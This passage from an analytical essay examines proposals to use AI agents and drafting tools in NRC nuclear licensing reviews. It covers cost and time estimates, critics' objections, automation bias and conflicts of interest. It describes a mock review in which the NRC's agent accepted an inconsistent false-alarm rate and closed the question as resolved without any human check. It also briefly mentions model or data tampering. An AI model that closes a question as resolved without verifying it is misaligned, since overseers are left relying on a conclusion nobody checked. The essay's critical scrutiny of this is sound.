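One protocol keeps the applicant's design data and the NRC's internal deliberations on separate systems. Only signed messages pass between them, and a shared host records every message permanently on the docket. For a simple question, the NRC's agent sends an information request and the applicant's agent replies. NRC staff can watch and intervene, but nobody has to approve the exchange. If the replies reveal a real gap, the NRC's agent drafts a formal request for additional information (RAI), which cannot go out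 until a named person signs it.

The demonstration was a mock review. Dave and colleagues built agents for both the NRC and the applicant, and gave them a hypothetical application to use PRO-AID, software that detects faulty sensors and equipment, on a sodium test loop at Argonne. In one exchange, the NRC's agent asked how the software decides that something has changed, then asked a follow-up question about detection times. The two rounds together took less than two minutes. In another exchange, the NRC's agent asked for evidence that the software had been validated. After two replies showed that the test reports were unfinished and had not had an independent quality check, it drafted a request for additional information (RAI) for a person to approve.

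The second exchange went as a good reviewer would want, but the first is less reassuring. The applicant's agent gave a false alarm probability of 1%, a window of 100 readings taken one per second, and a rate of less than one false alarm a day. If each window counts as one test, there are 864 tests a day, and a 1% probability means eight or nine false alarms. Another filter might remove most of them, but the NRC's agent did not follow up. The exchange was closed as resolved, and the protocol would not have required a person to look at it.

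### The $89 million estimate

Dave and colleagues estimate that agents could cut the cost of a full design review from $89 million to between $21 million and $44 million, and the time from 42 months to 15. The cost covers only the labour of handling RAIs, on both sides. They assume 4,000 questions, roughly the number in NuScale's first review, and $250 per hour of work. They then sort the questions by difficulty and assume how much of the labour the agents would replace. These are the figures for the middle scenario:

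| Type of question | Share of questions | Hours each | Labour replaced | Cost now | Cost with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 12% | 2 | 95% | $0.2M | under $0.1M |
| Standard | 24% | 12 | 85% | $2.9M | $0.5M |
| Complex | 57% | 120 | 72% | $68.4M | $19.6M |
| Novel | 7% | 240 | 55% | $17.5M | $8.0M |

The average question takes about 89 hours, so 4,000 questions at $250 an hour cost about $89 million. With agents, the cost falls to $28 million, plus less than $1 million for computing.

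The result depends almost entirely on the percentages of labour replaced, which the researchers estimated themselves. They cite studies of other kinds of office work in support. In one, consultants using AI worked 25% faster, yet even the researchers' conservative scenario halves the cost of a nuclear review.

The table also shows that complex questions, which need deep engineering analysis and coordination between several branches, account for 80% of the projected saving. Automating every routine question would save about $200,000. The estimate therefore depends on AI doing most of the difficult work. This undermines the usual argument for the proposal, which is that most of the NRC's questions are simple.

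The idea that most questions are simple comes from a study in which Dave and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to label 1,236 NRC documents on advanced reactors. The model labeled 95% of them as having no "blocking issue". They concluded that "the bulk of traffic is amenable to in-band agentic resolution", meaning that AI agents could settle most questions between themselves.

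A question with no blocking issue can still take an engineer weeks to answer, because a blocking issue here is only something outside the exchange that holds it up, such as waiting for a vendor's data or for NRC guidance. In addition, 69% of the documents were responses to requests for additional information (RAIs), so the applicant had already produced an answer, and the label doesn't measure how much work that took. Dave and colleagues report no check of the labels against human judgement. Even if every label is right, their table classes only 12% of questions as routine, or 36% if standard questions are included.

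The 15-month figure needs similar care. In this model, the time taken to resolve novel questions determines how long the process takes. Most of these questions can be handled together in 104 days: 15 for calculation, 84 for experts to check the drafts at three a day, and 5 for routing. The rest form chains in which each answer leads to another question, and six links at 27 days each add 162 days. The total is 266 days, or about nine months. Dave and colleagues add six months for work before filing, which brings the total to 15.

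They compare this with the 42 months that NuScale's whole technical review took, including valve tests. The model leaves out such tests and has no separate time for writing the safety evaluation or for the expert panel's review. It allows 15 days of calculation for a novel question, but NuScale's valve would have needed far more.

Most of the projected time saving does not depend on the protocol, since the model gives 21 months if each side uses AI on its own and keeps the present formal exchange. The NRC took only 22 months to review NuScale's second, partly familiar design without SimplifAI. The baseline is also dated because, as Dave and colleagues acknowledge, staff already settle simple matters through audits and short requests to confirm a fact, without a full RAI.

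A month before the paper appeared, its lead author compared "$28M cost, 15-month timeline" with $500 million and seven years in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026). That is a 94% cut in cost, compared with 68% in the paper's middle scenario. But the $500 million also covered NuScale's design work and testing, while the $28 million covers only the handling of questions. The paper's own baseline for that work is $89 million, so even if AI handled every question for free, more than $400 million of NuScale's bill would remain.

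## The dispute over review quality and independence

*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) makes the most detailed case against AI in nuclear licensing. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, published it in November 2025. Heidy Khlaaf is the institute's head AI scientist, and Sofia Guerra is a fellow of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering. They argue that AI companies misunderstand what licensing is for, and that language models make mistakes human reviewers will not reliably catch. The institute later called for a federal ban in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*.

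### Writing as a way of understanding

Guerra and Khlaaf see the documents as only a means to the purpose of licensing, which is that the people responsible for a reactor's risks should understand and control them. British regulators expect an operator to "demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards". An engineer who has to explain in writing why a valve will open may discover that she doesn't know, but she may never discover this if a language model writes a plausible explanation for her.

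Guerra and Khlaaf take their example from the slides Babayan showed the NRC in 2024. In one sample prompt, the user asks a model to describe an image of an intake well from a plant's renewal application. They object that nobody who needs help with such a diagram should be working on a licence. That is a fair criticism of the slides, but it is weak evidence about who will use the tool. At INL, nuclear safety analysts read the draft.

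DOE and its laboratories reply that experts still do the engineering and check the drafts. This is a good reply for plant descriptions and for moving a finished analysis into a new format, but much less convincing for hazard and accident analysis, where it is hard to separate the writing from the reasoning. When INL tried to recreate the Farley application with its models, the draft said engineers had carried out evaluations that nobody had performed, so an engineer who signed it would be vouching for analysis that was never done.

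*People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) helps frame the disagreement. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. AI would remove something valuable when people produce good cases because they struggle, but mostly drudgery when they produce them in spite of the struggle. Engineers must justify using AI for now, but Bloomfield, a British specialist in safety cases, expects the burden of proof to shift, so that they may one day have to justify not using it.

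Neither INL nor DOE tested whether engineers who start from an AI draft understand their plant less well. They could have asked two teams typical NRC questions and compared the answers, with one team having written its chapter by hand and the other having started from an AI draft.

### What NASA looked for

Guerra and Khlaaf rely on a March 2025 NASA review, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025). Graydon and Lehman examined whether the enthusiasm for AI in safety certification had a scientific basis. They found 14 works, including four preprints and two theses. Seven proposed using a language model to generate all or part of an assurance argument, six to generate "defeaters" (reasons an argument might fail), and four to translate arguments into a formal notation.

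Only eight of the 14 described a study of whether the method worked, and the studies were weak. Some researchers quizzed a model about notation, although the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce what people had already written. In one of these, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions about the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, and human assessors judged that it fully identified more than half of the known ones. But the examples in these studies were small and came from papers older than the models' training cut-off, so the models may have already seen the answers.

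Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had shown that the method works, and that there were good reasons to think it might reduce safety or fail to cut costs. They pointed out that thinking is the expensive part of a safety argument, so automating "some typing" may save little. As a cheaper alternative, they suggested that if a model can learn common patterns of failure from old arguments, engineers could use the same patterns as a checklist.

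The review shows that by early 2025 researchers had not properly checked whether AI-drafted arguments are worse than human ones. The models they had tried are now badly out of date. The INL and Everstar tests came later and used more realistic documents, but they would not have settled the question for Graydon and Lehman because neither had a human team write the same text for comparison.

### How much small errors matter

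Guerra and Khlaaf warn that even the smallest mistake in licensing can have "catastrophic and cascading consequences". They don't trace a particular drafting error to an accident, which would take more than one mistake. The error would have to hide a design flaw or set a wrong limit, the applicant's engineers and the NRC's reviewers would have to miss it, and the plant's other barriers would have to fail.

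Some errors do carry over into later work, though. A false leak rate like the one in INL's test could matter a lot, while a wordy paragraph about the reactor building is just a nuisance. The argument is therefore strong for safety limits and accident assumptions, but rather weak for much of the remaining text.

The evidence that such errors are likely is dated. Guerra and Khlaaf cite an OpenAI study in which GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude each scored below 50% on short factual questions, but two newer chatbots were far more accurate than GPT-4o in INL's 2026 comparison. Guerra and Khlaaf also contrast the older scores with the 95% to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems. This is a poor comparison because a model's score on a quiz and a safety system's chance of working are different quantities.

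Even so, that was one section of one document, and the best draft still contained an inconsistency. Guerra and Khlaaf also cite research in which small changes in wording cut models' accuracy on medical questions by up to 38%. INL saw the same sensitivity to wording when it asked about containment pressure. Newer models make fewer errors, but an applicant cannot assume they make none.

Security is a separate worry. Guerra and Khlaaf fear that an attacker could tamper with a model or its data so that it produces a convincing case for an unsafe plant, and that AI companies will end up with sensitive nuclear designs. INL ran Microsoft's tool on a government cloud, which limits who can see the files but does not rule out a problem in the model itself.

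### Whether people can catch them

DOE and the NRC rely on human review to catch errors. Guerra and Khlaaf answer that reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Even an expert may miss a subtle error in fluent text, and Guerra and Khlaaf think checking carefully enough to catch such errors would probably take longer than writing the document by hand.

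Better models could make the bias worse, because a reviewer who has found no mistakes in a hundred pages will probably read the next page faster than one who keeps finding them.

There is very little direct evidence on how well experts check AI-written safety documents. Graydon and Lehman stress that supervising a model is a different task from writing, and the studies they examined did not measure how well experts do it. INL's analysts noticed the impossible reactor power and the borrowed safety systems, so experts can catch gross errors, at least when their job is to evaluate the tool and they expect to find some. INL didn't plant any errors in the draft, so it cannot tell how many errors the analysts missed. DOE had one expert check 208 pages.

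A laboratory could easily run a better experiment by planting errors like the false leak rate in several documents, telling only some of the reviewers that AI wrote the documents, and counting the errors each group finds.

Citations let a reviewer check a number against its source, but they don't help with omissions, because a missing hazard has no citation. Nuclear News reported that DOE wants a review tool to document and resolve discrepancies, which would be useful once a person or program has noticed one. The NRC's assurance that staff make the decisions also leaves a gap, because a reviewer who accepts a summary too readily has still made the decision.

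To support their claim that checking would cancel out the savings, Guerra and Khlaaf cite an experiment from early 2025 in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer with AI tools. METR (2026), the AI evaluation group that ran the experiment, has since tried again with newer tools:

| Programmers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
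| 10 who returned, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. METR thinks the results therefore understate the benefit, and that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026.

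The 19% figure can no longer support a claim that AI slows experts down. The comparison with safety analysis was always loose, because analysts have no equivalent to running code to see whether it works. METR's finding that people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them can be quite unreliable has held up better, and INL's 50% saving is such an estimate.

### The proposed ban

The AI Now Institute wants the federal government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting, "where safety is at stake". It gives the reasons above and adds that language models tend to overgeneralise scientific conclusions.

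The institute's proposed ban is broader than the evidence supports. It does not distinguish between a model that invents an accident analysis and a chatbot that helps an NRC engineer find an old power uprate, although the risks are very different. A ban would also be hard to enforce as long as applicants do not have to disclose that they used AI. The objections support a narrower rule, under which applicants would disclose AI drafting and keep it out of hazard and accident analyses until someone has measured how well reviewers catch its mistakes.

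### Political pressure and a smaller staff

Congress created the NRC in 1974 by splitting the Atomic Energy Commission, because it had decided that one agency should not both promote reactors and regulate them. Longstreth and colleagues, who favour reform, recount how the commission handled Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit. In 1956 its chairman told Congress that he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking, although the safety review was unfinished. The commission then granted the construction permit, even though its expert committee had found that there was too little information to conclude the reactor could run safely. This permit was at issue in the 1961 Supreme Court case on reasonable assurance. After the plant reached full power, 2 of its 103 fuel assemblies melted, though no radiation escaped.

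Critics fear that the White House is now undoing that separation. On 18 February 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14215, which requires independent agencies to send significant draft rules to the White House for review and to follow his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair whom Guerra and Khlaaf cite, responded with an essay titled "Trump Just Assaulted the Independence of the Nuclear Regulator". The review requirement covers rules, not individual licences, so it gives the White House no direct say in whether a particular reactor is safe. But the president has other means of influence: he fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, and the administration placed staff from its Department of Government Efficiency at the NRC. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who supports nuclear energy, worried that these moves could undermine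 public support for it.

Deadlines put pressure on individual reviews. According to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026), fixed caps on the fees the agency can charge for work that leads to a safety evaluation took effect on 1 October 2026. The NRC based the caps on the time limits in Executive Order 14300 and left binding deadlines for final decisions to a later rule. Once a review reaches its cap, the applicant does not pay for further questions. A manager then has a reason to close open questions, and a neat AI summary makes that easier.

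The NRC also has fewer people to ask the questions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted a net loss of about 500 staff from July 2024 through June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, the NRC had barely used the hiring and pay powers Congress gave it in the ADVANCE Act. It had awarded $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people but had not used its new powers over direct hiring and pay.

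Departures from the NRC have slowed. The agency hired 72 people and lost 357 in the first nine months of fiscal year 2026, but from April to June it hired 55 and lost 68. Reviewers need experience to notice errors in fluent text, and the slowdown does not bring back the experience of those who retired.

The White House's 2027 budget proposal would shrink the NRC's workforce further, by 7%, or 196 full-time employees, FedScoop reported. Those figures imply a cut from about 2,800 employees to about 2,600. The NRC expected to use about 2,450 full-time equivalents in 2026, so if the two counts are comparable, it was already below the reduced level. The proposal would also cut the inspector general's funds by 24.2%. The NRC Office of the Inspector General had put reforming regulation "while Ensuring Regulatory Integrity" at the top of its list of challenges for the agency.

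Industry and reform groups are more optimistic. In Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands* (2026), government and industry experts say the push for faster licensing is starting to produce results. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits the NRC with cutting review times "without changing the diligence or substance of its evaluations". That may well be true of the reviews finished by then, but most predate SimplifAI and the fee caps. Longstreth and colleagues see "a real risk of overcorrection" and recommend narrow adjustments. They also want Congress to fund the NRC through general appropriations instead of application fees, which would remove the incentive the caps create.

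### Shared software, shared analysis

A reviewer adds little if they repeat the applicant's reasoning, and applicants and the NRC increasingly use the same AI products. Southern Nuclear, which operates the Farley plant, uses Microsoft Copilot agents in its engineering and licensing work, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft and Nvidia announce AI partnership to fast-track nuclear power plants*. NRC staff use Copilot Chat to compare licensing documents. Microsoft's drafting tool and the NRC's SimplifAI both run on OpenAI models.

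Even without collusion, two models with similar training may miss the same false statement, so using one to check the other's work would catch fewer errors than it seems to. The risk is smaller if the NRC's model works from different documents, and smaller still if an engineer does the technical evaluation without AI. The NRC could test this easily by giving SimplifAI the chapter from INL's case study and checking whether it flags boric acid in a gas-cooled reactor as an error.

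The agencies are also working more closely together. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* describes the Everstar test as a joint project of DOE, two national laboratories, two vendors and the NRC. The NRC has good reason to learn how such tools work before applicants use them, but it helped with a test that DOE presents as a success, and it may have to judge applications written with the same tool.

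In October 2025 the NRC and DOE added an agreement on advanced reactors to their memorandum of understanding, as part of the effort to speed up NRC approval of designs that DOE has authorised. Two months later, the NRC said its staff could observe parts of the DOE process if the developer wished. Longstreth and colleagues stress that neither DOE's approval nor successful operation at a DOE site is enough by itself for an NRC licence.

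The legal separation therefore remains, but AI could weaken it in practice. A tool like Everstar's can turn a DOE safety analysis into an NRC chapter in a day, and it will carry over any bad assumption in the original. An NRC reviewer who watched DOE accept that assumption may be less inclined to question it. The reviewer has to check the calculations behind the chapter, and faster drafting does not shorten that work.

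### Who gains from the tools

Microsoft sells a licensing tool and also buys nuclear power. Guerra and Khlaaf list its power-purchase agreements with Constellation Energy, which operates reactors, and Helion, a fusion company. Google has a similar agreement with Kairos Power, whose test reactors the NRC has reviewed. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has backed the reactor developer Oklo. The NRC rejected Oklo's first application in 2022 because the company had not supplied enough information. These companies gain if reactors open sooner, even if the software saves no money. An accident would hurt them, so they also have an interest in effective regulation.

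DOE also has a role in promoting nuclear energy, and it funds much of the research. Dave acknowledged in his slides that DOE's regulatory modernisation programme supported the proposal for AI agents on both sides of a review. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* describes a December 2025 talk by Rian Bahran, a senior DOE official, who imagined nuclear energy powering AI and AI shaping nuclear energy in "a virtuous cycle". In a comment republished by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf responded that the talk confirmed that using generative AI for licensing is DOE strategy, although it might once have looked like a set of isolated private projects.

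A source with an interest in the outcome can still be right. The most damaging evidence against Microsoft's tool comes from INL, a DOE laboratory that published the tool's errors in detail. The AI Now Institute also has commitments, and its reliance on GPT-4o's quiz scores deserves the same scrutiny as Microsoft's estimated range of savings. But the boldest untested claims come from Microsoft and DOE, which both want more reactors.
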